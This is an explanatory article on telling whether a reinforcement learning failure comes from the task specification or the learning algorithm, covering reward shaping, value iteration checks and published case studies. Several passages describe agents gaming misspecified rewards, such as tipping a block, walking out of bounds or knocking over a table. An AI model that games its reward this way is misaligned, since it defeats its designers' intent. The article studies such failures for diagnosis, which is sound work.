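# Diagnosing whether a reinforcement learning failure lies in the task specification or the learning algorithm

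## What can go wrong in a reinforcement learning run

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error how to make a series of decisions. Engineers use it to control robots, play games, manage communication networks and train language models. A run can fail because the designer set the wrong task and the program solved it, or because the task was right and the program never learned to solve it. Either failure can produce the same behavior, such as a robot spinning on the spot, but the first calls for a change to the task and the second for a change to the training.

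### A robot and a charger

Suppose a warehouse robot is low on battery and must reach a charger. The program that makes its decisions is the agent. Everything outside the program is the environment, which by convention includes the robot's own wheels and motors.

At each time step, the environment is in some state, which here consists of the robot's position, heading and remaining charge. The agent receives an observation, which may hold much less information than the state. Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning: An Overview* (2024) gives the example of a camera image of a door, which could come from many places that each need a different action. The agent then takes an action, such as rolling forward or turning left, and the environment moves to a new state and returns a reward, a single number. The reward here is 1 when the robot docks and 0 at every other step. An episode is one attempt, which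 here ends when the robot docks or its battery runs out. The agent's policy is its rule for turning observations into actions.

The agent's objective is the return, the sum of the rewards over the episode, usually with later rewards counting for less:

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

The discount factor γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that is 15 steps away is worth 0.99¹⁵ = 0.86 now, and the same reward 17 steps away is worth 0.84, so discounting generally favours policies that reach the goal sooner. It also keeps the sum of rewards finite when an episode has no end. At γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts.

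The standard mathematical form of such a task is a Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of the possible states, the possible actions, the probability of each next state given the present state and action, the rewards, and the discount factor. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the present state holds everything about the past that matters for the future. If the agent sees only part of the state, the task is a partially observable MDP, and the agent may need memory to do well.

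A policy's value function gives, for each state, the return to expect from there on under that policy. An optimal policy is one whose value no other policy can beat, and the optimal values satisfy

V∗(s) = maxₐ E[r + γV∗(s′)],

where a is the action, s′ is the next state and E is the average over chance. The value of standing in a given spot is the immediate reward of the best action plus the discounted value of wherever that action leads.

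"Optimal" here means optimal for the reward as written. The task metric is a separate quantity that measures what the designer wants. For this robot, it might be the share of attempts that end at the charger. Someone has to write the reward to agree with the task metric, because the mathematics doesn't guarantee that it will.

A policy can come from planning or from learning. Machado's lecture slides for a University of Alberta course define planning as any computation that takes a model of the environment as input and produces or improves a policy. *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, 2022) distinguishes planning from learning by uncertainty, since a planner has the full model and the transitions and rewards are therefore known. Given an exact floor plan and the exact effect of every motor command, a computer could solve the equation above state by state without moving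 the robot. A learning algorithm has to find the policy from experience. Learning is the usual choice because, as Murphy points out, the model is typically unknown and the states are often too complex to list in a table.

### The parts of the task and the parts of the learner

The task specification is everything that defines the agent's problem, and the learning algorithm is everything that searches for a policy. Each has several parts, and any part can fail by itself.

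| Part | Belongs to | A plain failure for the charger robot |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | Specification | Every step near the charger pays, and docking ends the payments, so the best policy parks beside the charger and never docks. |
| Observations | Specification | Two corridors look identical to the camera, and only one leads to the charger. |
| Actions | Specification | The robot can turn only in jumps of 30 degrees and cannot line up with the dock. |
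| Termination rule | Specification | Every step costs a little, and leaving the building ends the episode free of charge, so the best policy leaves by the nearest exit. |
| Discount factor | Specification | γ is so low that a trifle nearby outweighs the charger. |
| Constraints | Specification | No route satisfies both the speed limit and the time limit. |
| Exploration | Algorithm | Random driving never once reaches the dock, so no reward ever arrives. |
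| Update rule | Algorithm | The robot docks now and then, but the updates fail to make docking more likely. |
| Network | Algorithm | The neural network is too small to represent the route. |
| Hyperparameters | Algorithm | The learning rate is too high, and the policy lurches from one habit to another. |
| Implementation | Algorithm | The learner's code pairs each reward with the wrong action. |

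Failures of the learning algorithm are often described as exploration failures or optimisation failures. In an exploration failure, training never, or too rarely, produces the behaviour that would earn the highest return. In an optimisation failure, training sometimes produces that behaviour, but the policy does not learn to repeat it.

Most of the failures in the table have occurred in practice, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet* (Irpan, 2018) collects many examples. In one published project, a robot arm had to lift a red block, and the reward depended on the height of the block's bottom face. One policy learned to tip the block over, which raises the bottom face. In a story Irpan heard by word of mouth, a colleague's agent had to navigate a room, and the episode ended without penalty whenever the agent walked out of bounds. Negative rewards were plentiful inside the room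 and positive ones were hard to get, so the policy learned to walk out immediately. On the algorithm side, a simulated arm began training with random weights that produced near-maximal forces at every joint. It spun at full speed, and exploration never got it out of the spin in that run.

Other writers draw a similar line between the task and the algorithm. *FARL* (Jin, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated system for designing reinforcement learning set-ups and divides a set-up into a "learning interface" (observations and reward) and a solver configuration (learner, hyperparameters, exploration and number of training steps). *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) separates the problem definition from the algorithm but treats implementation and evaluation as further layers. Evaluation can be at fault even when the task and the learner are not, as when a result from a single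 training run disappears on repetition.

### Cases on the border

The discount factor γ is formally part of the task, but people tune it like a hyperparameter. Stable-Baselines3, the library Jin and colleagues used to train their agents, makes it a setting of the learning algorithm, alongside the learning rate. Yet changing γ can change which policy is optimal. Suppose a parcel worth a reward of 0.2 lies 2 steps from the robot, and fetching it leaves too little charge to reach the dock 15 steps away. At γ = 0.99 the dock is worth 0.86 and the parcel 0.20, so the optimal policy docks. At γ = 0.85 the dock is worth 0.09 and the parcel 0.14, so even a perfect learner would fetch the parcel and strand the robot. But γ also affects how hard the learning is, since a longer horizon usually means noisier estimates of the return. If a run improves after someone changes γ, the reason may therefore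 be that the optimal policy changed or that learning became easier.

Bugs are also awkward to classify, and it helps to go by where the bug sits, whatever anybody intended. If the environment's code fails to end the episode at docking, the robot can back out and dock again for another reward of 1. The optimal policy for the task as coded is then to do so forever, so the fault is in the specification. If the environment ends the episode correctly but the learner's code misses the signal, the learner adds the value of a next state that will never come, which Bista lists among the most common errors in return computation. That fault is in the algorithm, because the task is intact. A programmer might describe the two bugs in nearly the same words, since both concern the end of the episode.

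An unintended specification fault can also come from the simulated world. In another of Irpan's second-hand stories, a simulated arm had to reach a point above a table. The code defined the point relative to the table, and nothing anchored the table to the floor. The policy learned to hit the table hard enough to knock it over, and the target landed next to the end of the arm.

Some rewards are correct but very hard to learn from. The charger robot's reward of 1 for docking has the optimal policy the designer wants, but a learner that starts by driving at random may never dock and so never receive the reward. *Automating the Refinement of Reinforcement Learning Specifications* (2025) uses the term "specification failures" for task descriptions from which existing algorithms cannot learn satisfactory policies, and its remedy is to refine the description. On the definitions above, however,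 if a specification's optimal policy is good, the failure lies in the algorithm, even if rewriting the reward is the easiest fix. Similarly, multiplying every reward by 10 doesn't change the ranking of policies, but Irpan cites a finding by Henderson and colleagues that such a constant can change performance significantly.

### Why the symptom does not give the cause

A first check is to compare the return with the task metric. A high return with a low task metric suggests a problem with the reward, while low values for both suggest a problem with the learner. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) automates this check for rewards that include shaping, which is extra reward for progress towards the goal. A mean reward above 0.5 with a success rate below 0.2 triggers a warning that the agent may be collecting shaping reward without finishing the task. If both are below 0.1, the warning is that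 the shaping may be too weak. The paper calls the first rule a heuristic and "not proof of reward hacking" (collecting reward in ways the designer did not intend), and its control experiments found false positives in some environments.

Neither half of the check is fully reliable. Low return with low success is the weaker clue, since it can result from a poor learner, a missing observation, a bug or a reward that carries too little information. *SOLE-R1* (2026), which trains robots on rewards from a model that watches video, attributes its own low-return failures mostly to uninformative rewards, which were sometimes too flat or too noisy to drive learning.

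High return with low success is better evidence against the reward, but "high" is relative to the best return available, which is usually unknown. Irpan describes a run on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged robot rewarded for its forward speed, that ended with the robot travelling along on its back. He classifies this as an exploration failure, although it looks like a bad reward. He guesses that falling forward beat standing still early in training, that a harder push then turned the fall into a backflip for slightly more reward, and that from there wriggling forward was easier to learn than getting up and running. The policy's return was respectable, but the same reward allowed a higher one. *Q-Learning Lab*'s developers (2026) did misread a learning failure as a bad reward while building their teaching tool, at first mistaking an under-trained agent in a small gridworld for a reward hacker.

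Irpan also thinks that reward hacking is the exception and that bad local optima like the HalfCheetah one are much more common. This is one practitioner's impression from 2018, not based on a count of cases.

Chance also makes failures harder to diagnose. Irpan trained the same algorithm ten times on Pendulum, one of the simplest continuous control tasks, changing only the random seed. Three of the runs failed. The task was the same in all ten, so it can hardly explain the difference, but a designer who had trained only once and seen a failure could not have known that. Irpan writes that when his code did no better than random, he could not tell whether he had a bug, bad hyperparameters or bad luck.

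Training for longer also doesn't establish whether the fault lies in the task specification or the learning algorithm. Jin and colleagues trained Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, with the benchmark's own reward and a standard learning algorithm. It covered 81.9 metres on average after 5 million training steps, but 37.0 metres after 10 million. Two explanations could account for this drop. The algorithm may have become unstable, or it may have got better at earning reward but worse at covering ground, since Ant's usual reward includes a bonus for every step spent in a healthy posture.

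### What a wrong diagnosis costs

Misattribution means blaming the specification for a fault of the algorithm, or the reverse. If the reward is bad and the designer responds by switching to a stronger learner, that learner will pursue the bad reward more effectively. Bista gives a hypothetical example in which a learned policy routes a company's network traffic. It raises the reward from the existing controller's 14.2 to 18.7, but it also raises the 95th-percentile delay from 19.5 to 31.8 milliseconds, which is over the agreed limit. Bista argues that changing the learning algorithm, from PPO to SAC for instance, would be the wrong place to start, because the reward gives too little weight to the slowest traffic. A policy retrained with safety built in brings the delay down to 18.7 milliseconds but earns a reward of only 16.4, so a designer who looked only at reward would have rejected it.

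The opposite error is to rewrite a sound reward to suit a weak learner. Jin and colleagues tested agents on DoorKey, a task in which an agent on a small grid must pick up a key, open a door and reach the exit. When they changed only the learner and its hyperparameters, keeping the observations, reward and exploration method fixed, the completion rate rose from 20% to 100%. A designer who saw only the 20% result could easily have concluded, wrongly, that the reward needed work.

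Rewriting the reward would also have been risky, because shaping can create a specification fault where there was none. For example, if the charger robot learns too slowly, the designer might add a reward of 0.1 for every step towards the charger but no penalty for steps away. Ignoring the battery, with γ = 0.99, driving 15 steps to the dock now has a return of about 2.3. Rocking back and forth forever has a return of about 5.0, so a good learner will do that instead of docking.

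Changing everything at once avoids the diagnosis but can take many more training steps. Jin and colleagues' automated search produced a policy that reached 97.1% success on a task in which a simulated hand moves an object to a target. Training that policy took 5 million steps, while the whole search took 408.4 million.

Several kinds of evidence are easier to get. Theory can establish how much of a shortfall a perfect learner would remove. With an exact model of the warehouse, a planner can compute the optimal policy and show whether it docks. Without one, an engineer can drive the robot to the charger by hand and check whether that trip earns more under the written reward than the agent's behavior does, or work out whether any route satisfies the constraints. Giving the agent its true position for one experiment tests whether its observations are causing the failure. Training logs record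 whether the robot ever touched the dock, and repeated runs with other seeds, algorithms and amounts of training show how much the failure changes when the task stays the same. Other evidence comes from studies of how practitioners and automated tools attribute failures, and from case reports in which the first diagnosis was wrong.

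## What theory says about separating the two causes

Besides the learned policy, a diagnosis involves two others. One is the best policy available, meaning the one that scores highest on the task metric M. The other is the policy that a perfect learner would produce from the written specification. Call their scores M(best) and M(spec), and the learned policy's score M(learned). Then

M(best) − M(learned) = [M(best) − M(spec)] + [M(spec) − M(learned)].

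The left side is the shortfall of the learned policy. The first bracket is the specification gap and the second is the learning gap. The equation always holds because M(spec) cancels.

Suppose M is the number of times the charger robot docks in 100 attempts, and the best policy docks every time. The written reward gives points for each step near the charger and a bonus for docking. Docking stops the per-step points, so the policy that maximizes this reward docks only when the robot starts with too little charge to collect many of them, which happens in 40 attempts. The learned policy steers badly and often docks by accident while hovering beside the charger, so it docks 70 times. The specification gap is 100 − 40 = 60 and the learning gap is 40 − 70 = −30.

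The specification gap can't be negative, since no policy scores higher than the best one, but the learning gap can. Here the learner optimizes the reward imperfectly, which hides half of the damage the reward would otherwise do. An engineer who sees a score of 70 and improves the learner will eventually push the score towards 40, although it may rise for a while first. In experiments, stronger agents have sometimes scored worse on the task metric too.

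The score of 70 alone doesn't show how much of the shortfall comes from each cause. If the reward's optimum scored 100, the same 70 would mean a specification gap of 0 and a learning gap of 30, and better training would be the right response. M(learned) is easy to measure and M(best) is often easy to bound, so the missing number is usually M(spec). A learning gap of zero doesn't prove that training found the optimal policy, because the learned policy may earn far less return and happen to match the optimal one on the task metric.

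### Rewards with several optimal policies

The equation assumes that the specification has one optimal policy, but many rewards have several, and these can score differently on the task metric. With γ = 1 and a single reward for docking, a robot that drives straight to the dock earns the same return as one that scrapes along the shelves on the way. If the optimal policies' task scores range from 40 to 100, the specification gap can be anywhere from 0 to 60.

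*Expectation Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2024) defines a reward as misspecified if any policy that is optimal for the robot violates the user's expectations. Requiring only one optimal policy to be good would be too lenient, because a reward of zero everywhere would pass, since every policy is optimal for it, including the best one. Under the strict definition, the worst optimal policy determines the size of the specification gap. But if the learned policy is itself optimal for the reward, it makes more sense to attribute its whole shortfall to the specification, since no learner could achieve a higher return.

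Making some policies optimal can also force others to be optimal. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) proves that a set of policies is the optimal set for some reward only if each state has a list of actions and the set contains exactly the policies that always choose from those lists. Suppose the robot passes two junctions whatever it does. If turning left at both is optimal, and so is turning right at both, then turning left and then right is optimal too, and so is tossing a coin each time. A designer who wants only the first two policies to be optimal can't achieve that with a reward that depends only on the current state.

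Near-ties, such as the charger robot's 15-step and 17-step routes, are harder to classify. The shorter route has the higher return, so a robot that takes the longer one has a learning fault under the definitions used here. But the difference in return is only 0.02, which may be smaller than the noise in the learner's estimates, and a designer who cares about those two steps could reasonably change the reward to widen the gap.

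### Why the place of the fix does not prove the place of the fault

Editing the reward may make a run start working even if the original reward defined the right task. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney et al., 2021) notes that reward can define the task and can also supply "bread crumbs" that help the agent learn. An edit may therefore make learning easier without changing the task.

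In 1999 Ng, Harada and Russell gave a form of shaping that guarantees this. The designer picks a potential Φ, a function that assigns a number to every state, and adds the following to the reward for a move from s to s′:

F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Over an episode, the γΦ(s′) from each step cancels the −Φ(s) from the next one once discounting is applied. If the final state has a potential of zero, only −Φ(start) remains. Every policy receives the same amount, so their ranking stays the same. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) characterises all the reward transformations that preserve optimal policies.

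The formula fixes the charger robot's earlier shaping, under which rocking back and forth earned more than docking. If Φ is −0.1 times the number of steps to the dock, a step forward from 15 steps away earns 0.114 and the step back earns −0.085. Rocking forever earns a discounted total of 1.5. Driving to the dock earns the same 1.5 from shaping, plus 0.86 for docking, so docking comes out ahead by 0.86, the same margin as without shaping.

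Potential-based shaping preserves the optimal policy, but a poor potential can still slow learning (Brown University, 2024, course slides). Any shaping reward without the potential form changes the optimal policy in at least one environment, according to the same slides, though not necessarily in the one at hand.

Many algorithms keep Q-values, which are estimates of the return from taking a given action in a given state. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora proves that a learner with shaping makes the same updates as a learner without it whose initial Q-values include the potential. One engineer could therefore edit the reward, another could edit the learner's starting values, and both would get the same training run. This means that the location of a successful fix doesn't show whether the fault was in the reward or the learner.

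Most reward edits are not guaranteed to preserve the optimal policy. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, a study of a simulated humanoid learning to run, reports that most successful robotics work uses simpler shaping that may change the optimum. In the study's tests, potential-based shaping sped up learning only marginally, although it was less sensitive to how the designer scaled it. An improvement after an ordinary reward edit could therefore come from a better task specification, a reward that is easier to learn from, or both.

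The inference fails in the other direction too. In the 100/40/70 example, an engineer could "fix" the robot by stopping training early, which changes the algorithm but leaves the fault in the reward.

Even adding a constant to the reward at every step can change the task. A bonus c on each of T steps adds c(1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ) to the return. This amount is the same for every policy only if T is the same. If the policy affects when the episode ends, a positive bonus favours longer episodes and a negative one favours shorter ones. With γ = 0.99 and a bonus of 0.1, docking after 15 steps gives a return of about 2.3, but driving around forever gives 10 (again ignoring the battery). To correct this using potential-based shaping, the bonus on the last step must be 10 instead of 0.1, which is the value of receiving 0.1 on that step and every later one. The bonuses then add 10 to the return of every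 policy, however long the episode lasts.

### Tasks that no reward can express

The discussion so far has assumed that a correct reward exists and the designer failed to choose it. Abel and colleagues asked whether a correct reward always exists. They considered Markov rewards, which depend only on the current state, the action and the next state, in environments with finitely many states and actions. They studied three types of task: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, and a ranking of trajectories (sequences of states and actions). For each type, they found tasks that no Markov reward captures.

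Their smallest interesting example has two states and two actions, and the agent must use each action in exactly one state. If a reward makes both policies that do this optimal, then both actions are optimal in both states, so the two policies that repeat one action are optimal too. No reward can therefore make only the intended policies optimal. "Always move in the same direction" on a grid fails for the same reason, since if going north all the way and going east all the way are both optimal, so is every zigzag between them.

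Tasks that no reward can express also turn up when tasks are chosen at random. In small environments, typically with four states and three actions, Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting and checked whether a reward existed for each set. In nearly all settings, some sets had none, and the share without one grew as the acceptable policies became less alike. However, random sets of policies are a poor guide to what people ask robots to do.

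A task can be inexpressible in this sense without having a specification gap. The proof in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* includes a way to make any single deterministic policy the only optimal one, by giving a reward of 0 for the action it takes in each state and −1 for any other. If the designer would accept a robot that always goes north, such a reward leaves no gap. The impossibility matters when the designer needs the whole set of policies, or when the best policy is random or depends on the past. For example, no Markov reward makes playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability the only optimal policy. The method also requires knowing the best policy beforehand, which leaves little to learn.

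For a small environment with known dynamics, an algorithm by Abel and colleagues either finds a reward that correctly expresses the task or establishes that none exists. It computes how often each state is visited by each acceptable policy and by each policy in a "fringe", the policies that differ from an acceptable one in a single action. It then uses linear programming to look for a reward that makes the acceptable policies equally good and better than every policy in the fringe. The running time is polynomial in the size of the problem. Abel and colleagues also prove that a task can have a correct reward in each of several environments without having one reward that is correct in all of them. A designer who checks a reward separately in two warehouses, adjusting it each time, may therefore still have no reward that works in both.

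When no reward works, neither tuning the reward nor improving the learner will help, and the designer has to change the form of the specification. Mechergui and Sreedharan mention adding a record of the past to the state. If the state includes the direction of the robot's first move, an ordinary reward can penalise any departure from it. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that a reward made of several numbers instead of one can characterise any set of deterministic policies without changing the state.

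### Goals with a solution but no guarantee of learning it

Some designers state the goal in linear temporal logic (LTL), a formal language for claims about sequences of events, instead of using numerical rewards. "F goal" means the goal eventually happens, and "G upright" means the pole always stays upright. The agent tries to maximize the probability that the formula is true. Such a goal can be impossible to learn reliably even when it is exactly what the designer wants.

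The standard here is "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learning. For any ε and δ the user picks, the algorithm must produce, after N samples, a policy within ε of the optimum with probability at least 1 − δ in every environment. N may grow with the number of states and actions and with the precision demanded, but not too fast. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, show why "eventually reach h" can't meet this standard.

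In one thought experiment, an agent is in a room with two buttons. Pressing one button opens the way to h with a small probability p and otherwise does nothing. Pressing the other drops the agent, with the same probability p, into a pit q that it cannot leave. The good button is the left one in world 1 and the right one in world 2.

1. In either world, pressing the good button again and again reaches h with probability 1, however small p is. The optimal policy is perfect.
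2. If training has never produced an exit from the room, the data look the same in both worlds. Whatever the algorithm does, in at least one world its chance of picking a near-optimal policy is no better than a half. Using both buttons equally doesn't help, since that ends in the pit half the time.
3. The chance of seeing no exit in N samples is at least (1 − p)ᴺ, so in one of the worlds the chance of failure is at least ½(1 − p)ᴺ.
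4. For that to be no more than δ, N must be at least log(2δ)/log(1 − p).
5. As p shrinks, this bound grows without limit, and the algorithm doesn't know p.

With δ = 0.1, the bound is 161 samples for p = 0.01, 1,609 for p = 0.001, and about 1.6 million for p = 0.000001. The bound keeps growing as p shrinks, so no N chosen beforehand is large enough for every p.

Discounted reward avoids this problem because it gives little weight to the slow cases. At γ = 0.99 and p of one in a million, a reward of 1 for reaching h is worth only about 0.0001 at the start, so a learner that picks the wrong button loses almost nothing, even though the same mistake loses everything under the LTL goal.

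Yang and colleagues extend the argument to every LTL formula whose truth can't be settled within a fixed number of steps, and show that the other formulas are learnable. The concurrent paper *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reaches the same negative result for safety goals and for long-run average reward. Yang and colleagues also ran published LTL algorithms on the two-button problem with p between 0.1 and 0.001. The algorithms needed more samples for a 90% chance of a near-optimal policy as p got smaller.

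On the definitions used here, this is a learning failure with no specification gap, yet no better learner can provide the guarantee. The proof holds even when the algorithm can try any action in any state, so better exploration would not help. Yang and colleagues list remedies that change the problem or add knowledge: giving the goal a deadline ("dock within 500 steps"), using a softened version of the logic, or telling the algorithm the smallest transition probability in the environment. One can also accept a weaker guarantee. However, the theorem concerns the worst-case environment. In a warehouse where every event that matters is common, an LTL goal may be learnable, and a failed run there needs another explanation.

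### Limited agents do better with the wrong reward

Because a real agent has limited memory, planning depth and training time, the reward that produces the best results may differ from the true objective. *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) defines the optimal reward for a given agent as the one that leads to the highest expected fitness (the designer's measure of performance) when that agent learns from it across the environments of interest.

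In one experiment by Singh and colleagues, an agent lives on a 6 × 6 grid with food in one corner and water in another. Fitness rises by one for each step on which the agent isn't hungry. Drinking earns no fitness, but a thirsty agent can't eat. They tried 3,240 rewards, each with the best learning and exploration rates they found for it, over lifetimes of 75,000 steps. Many of the rewards beat those based on fitness alone, and every one that did penalised thirst. The penalty had to be about the right size, because agents with too strong an incentive to drink didn't eat often enough.

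The learning algorithm, Q-learning, would find the optimal policy for the fitness-based reward given unlimited experience. The problem was therefore slow learning, and changing the reward fixed it.

*Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* (Sorg, Singh and Lewis, 2010) describes a more extreme case. A simulated bird looks for a worm at the ends of three corridors. The bird can't see the worm until it reaches it, and can't remember where it has looked.

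| Agent | Worms eaten per step |
|---|---|
| Random actions | 0.0060 |
| Limited agent, reward for eating worms | 0.0000086 |
| Limited agent, best reward found | 0.0745 |
| Agent that remembers where it has looked | 0.1153 |

The limited bird did far worse than chance when it was rewarded for exactly what the designer wanted. The best reward gave most of its weight to actions the bird hadn't taken recently, which kept it moving from corridor to corridor. The last row shows that the original task had a good policy, but the limited bird couldn't represent it. Anyone who saw only the second and third rows would conclude that the original reward was wrong.

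That verdict assumes that policies with memory are available. If the hardware can't store anything, the best available policy scores less than 0.1153, and part of the apparent learning gap no longer counts toward the shortfall. Both gaps are defined only relative to a set of available policies, so a designer comparing two diagnoses should check that they use the same set.

The benefit of a different reward also depends on how limited the agent is. In another version, the bird could see the worm but plan only a limited number of steps ahead. Sorg and colleagues found that a different reward helped at intermediate planning depths but made no difference at depth 8 or more, where the bird could already plan a path to any worm. They conjecture that, in general, the advantage shrinks as agents approach having no limits. In *Strong Mitigation*, Bratman, Singh and colleagues later called such results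 "weak mitigation" because they establish that helpful rewards exist. Finding those rewards is a separate problem, and Singh and colleagues had to test thousands of candidates on a tiny grid.

### Misspecified relative to whom?

In the work on limited agents, a reward is judged by what a particular agent achieves with it. Mechergui and Sreedharan instead judge it by the user's expectations. In their framework, a user has a mental model of the agent's world, expects the agent to visit some states and avoid others, and writes a reward that would produce this behavior if the model were right. The reward is misspecified if an optimal policy in the agent's actual world violates one of those expectations.

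Mechergui and Sreedharan give the example of a robot with two switches, one leading to a safe state and the other to an unsafe one. The user has the switches mixed up, so any reward that looks right to the user sends the robot to the unsafe state. They conclude that there is no single "true" reward to recover in this case, which counts against methods that treat the written reward as evidence about a true one.

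In this case, the whole shortfall is a specification gap under the two-gap equation, because a perfect learner ends up in the unsafe state. But the equation doesn't show why the designer wrote that reward, and the useful correction is to the user's belief about the switches. Mechergui and Sreedharan propose an algorithm that infers which states the user might want visited or avoided, and asks about them when it can't satisfy all of these possible preferences at once. On grids of up to 12 × 12, it needed about 14 questions on average in the hardest setting. However, it requires full models of both the robot's world and the user's beliefs, and the framework doesn't cover simple coding errors in the reward.

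The paper also gives two versions of its central definition, which differ in how they treat learning failures. Under the informal version, a reward is misspecified when the policy the agent finds doesn't meet the user's expectations, so a sound reward would count as misspecified if the agent were badly trained. The formal version is the one to use for diagnosis because it covers only optimal policies, which excludes the learner's mistakes.

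A user can be wrong about the agent's ability as well as its environment. The framework represents beliefs about ability with a function that gives the policies the user expects the agent to choose, but the paper excludes users who underestimate the agent. Such a user might assume the robot is too clumsy to hover beside the charger, as in the 100/40/70 example, and see nothing wrong with the reward until the robot is trained with a better learning algorithm.

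## Planning with the true environment model

A planner with an exact model of the environment can supply M(spec), the missing number in the two-gap equation. The test compares three policies: the one the designer intended, the one the planner derives from the specification, and the one the agent learned. The planner doesn't use exploration, a neural network or random seeds, so if its policy misbehaves, they can't be the cause.

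### Value iteration and how to read its result

For a small environment, the usual exact planner is value iteration, which turns the equation for optimal values into an update. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives it as

Vₖ₊₁(s) ← maxₐ Σ p(s′, r | s, a)[r + γVₖ(s′)],

where p(s′, r | s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′ with reward r, and the sum runs over every possible outcome. As an algorithm:

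1. Set the value of every state to 0. States that end the episode keep this value throughout.
2. For each remaining state, work out the right-hand side for every action and store the largest result as the state's new value.
3. Repeat step 2 until no value changes by more than a tiny tolerance. With γ below 1, each sweep shrinks the largest error by at least a factor of γ, so the values always settle.
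4. In each state, pick the action with the largest result, and note any ties. These choices are the optimal policy.

The engineer then runs the planned and learned policies in the environment and records the return and task metric for each. In the table below, a "good" policy does about as well on the task metric as the intended policy.

| Planned policy | Learned policy | Likely fault |
|---|---|---|
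| Good | Bad, with a lower return than the planned policy | The learning algorithm, if the agent can observe everything it needs |
| Bad | Bad, with about the same return | The specification |
| Bad | Bad, with a lower return | Both. The specification should be fixed first, because better training would only bring the agent closer to a bad policy. |
| Bad | Good, with a lower return | The specification, with a weak learner hiding the damage |
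| Good | Bad, with the same return | The specification, which has several optimal policies and doesn't exclude the bad ones |

The planner has to solve the same problem the agent faced, with the same termination rule and γ. The comparison also has to allow for ties between optimal actions. *Q-Learning Lab*, the teaching tool whose developers mistook an under-trained agent for a reward hacker, counts a learned action as correct if it is one of the optimal actions in that state. By this measure, its agents matched the planner in 98.5% of states on average after 50,000 training episodes with the tool's normal rewards. The mismatches were in states far from the start that the agents rarely visited. Such mismatches barely affect the return, so the table compares returns instead of counting differing actions.

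Researchers have also used value iteration to grade reward functions written by experts.

### A pit that pays

The developers' misreading came from a grid of 25 cells:

```
S  .  .  .  .
.  W  .  P  .
.  .  .  W  .
.  P  .  .  .
.  .  .  .  G
```

The agent starts at S and moves up, down, left or right. Reaching the goal, G, gives a reward of +10 and ends the episode. Entering a pit, P, also ends the episode and normally gives a reward of −10. Every other move gives −0.1, including a bump into a wall (W) or the edge of the grid. The discount factor is 0.95. The goal is eight steps from the start, and each pit is four steps from it.

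Value iteration works backwards from the goal. A cell next to G is worth 10, the reward for the final step. A cell two steps away is worth −0.1 + 0.95 × 10 = 9.40, and a cell three steps away is worth −0.1 + 0.95 × 9.40 = 8.83. The values continue through 8.29, 7.77, 7.29 and 6.82 to 6.38 at the start. Written as a single sum, the route to the goal is worth

0.95⁷ × 10 − 0.1 × (1 + 0.95 + … + 0.95⁶) = 6.98 − 0.60 = 6.38.

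If a pit pays R, the four-step route to it is worth

0.95³ × R − 0.1 × (1 + 0.95 + 0.95²) = 0.857R − 0.285.

The developers set the pit reward first to +5 and then to +20. For each value, they trained a Q-learning agent with ten random seeds.

| Pit reward | Value of the pit route | Value of the goal route | Optimal policy | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +5 | 4.00 | 6.38 | Go to the goal | Pit in 10 of 10 seeds |
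| +20 | 16.86 | 6.38 | Go to the pit | Pit in 10 of 10 seeds |

In both cases, the agents end up in a pit every time. At +20, the pit is the best choice under the written reward, so the agents learned the optimal policy for a bad specification. At +5, the optimal policy still goes to the goal and would have earned 6.38, but the agents earned only about 4.0. The developers explain this as an exploration failure. A pit is closer than the goal and ends the episode, so an agent that keeps falling in seldom gets far enough to find the +10. They report that 100% of the training episodes at +5 ended in a pit, which left the agents with almost no data for learning the goal's value.

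The threshold between the two cases is R = 7.774, where 0.857R − 0.285 equals 6.38. The developers found it by numerical search, but it also follows from the values above. In the cell directly above the upper pit, three steps from the start, the agent can step into the pit, collect R and end the episode. It can also head for the goal, which is five steps away, and that is worth 7.774. Stepping into the pit is better only if R is larger than 7.774.

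The optimal policy under the +5 pit reward was already the right one, but the developers at first mistook the agent's behaviour for reward hacking. This was an easy mistake, since someone had just put a reward on the pit and the agent went straight to it. Restoring the normal pit reward of −10 would have seemed to confirm the misdiagnosis, because agents do learn to reach the goal with that reward. The developers now recommend computing the optimal policy for the edited reward before judging the agent's behaviour.

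The diagnosis also depends on γ. At γ = 0.85, the same calculation gives a threshold of 4.90, so a pit with a reward of +5 becomes the optimal destination. An engineer who planned with γ = 0.95 but trained the agent with γ = 0.85 would wrongly blame the learning algorithm when the agent correctly followed its specification.

### Environments with millions of states

Value iteration needs a table of every state, and such tables can be built even for some video games. Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, built them for 155 deterministic environments from common benchmarks, using a program that enumerates every state and records the result of every action. The collection, called BRIDGE, covers 67 Atari games, 55 levels from the Procgen games and 33 small gridworlds. The largest environments have tens of millions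 of states. Episodes last between 10 and 200 steps, because longer ones would have made some of the tables too big.

Laidlaw and colleagues then trained two widely used deep reinforcement learning algorithms, PPO and DQN, for five million steps on each of the 155 environments. PPO found an optimal policy in 95 and DQN in 117. At least one of them succeeded in 119, so DQN must have solved 24 that PPO did not. The tables give the best possible return under the same reward, so every failure to reach it is a learning failure, including those in the 36 environments that neither algorithm solved. This standard is strict, since a policy slightly short of the optimum counts as a failure. The comparison can't reveal a specification gap because it measures only return, not whether the best-scoring play is what a game's designer would want.

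Laidlaw and colleagues also used the tables to help explain PPO's failures. They computed the Q-values of a policy that chooses every action at random, then checked whether always taking the action with the highest value would be optimal. It was optimal in 104 of the 155 environments, including 84% of those that PPO solved and 40% of those it didn't.

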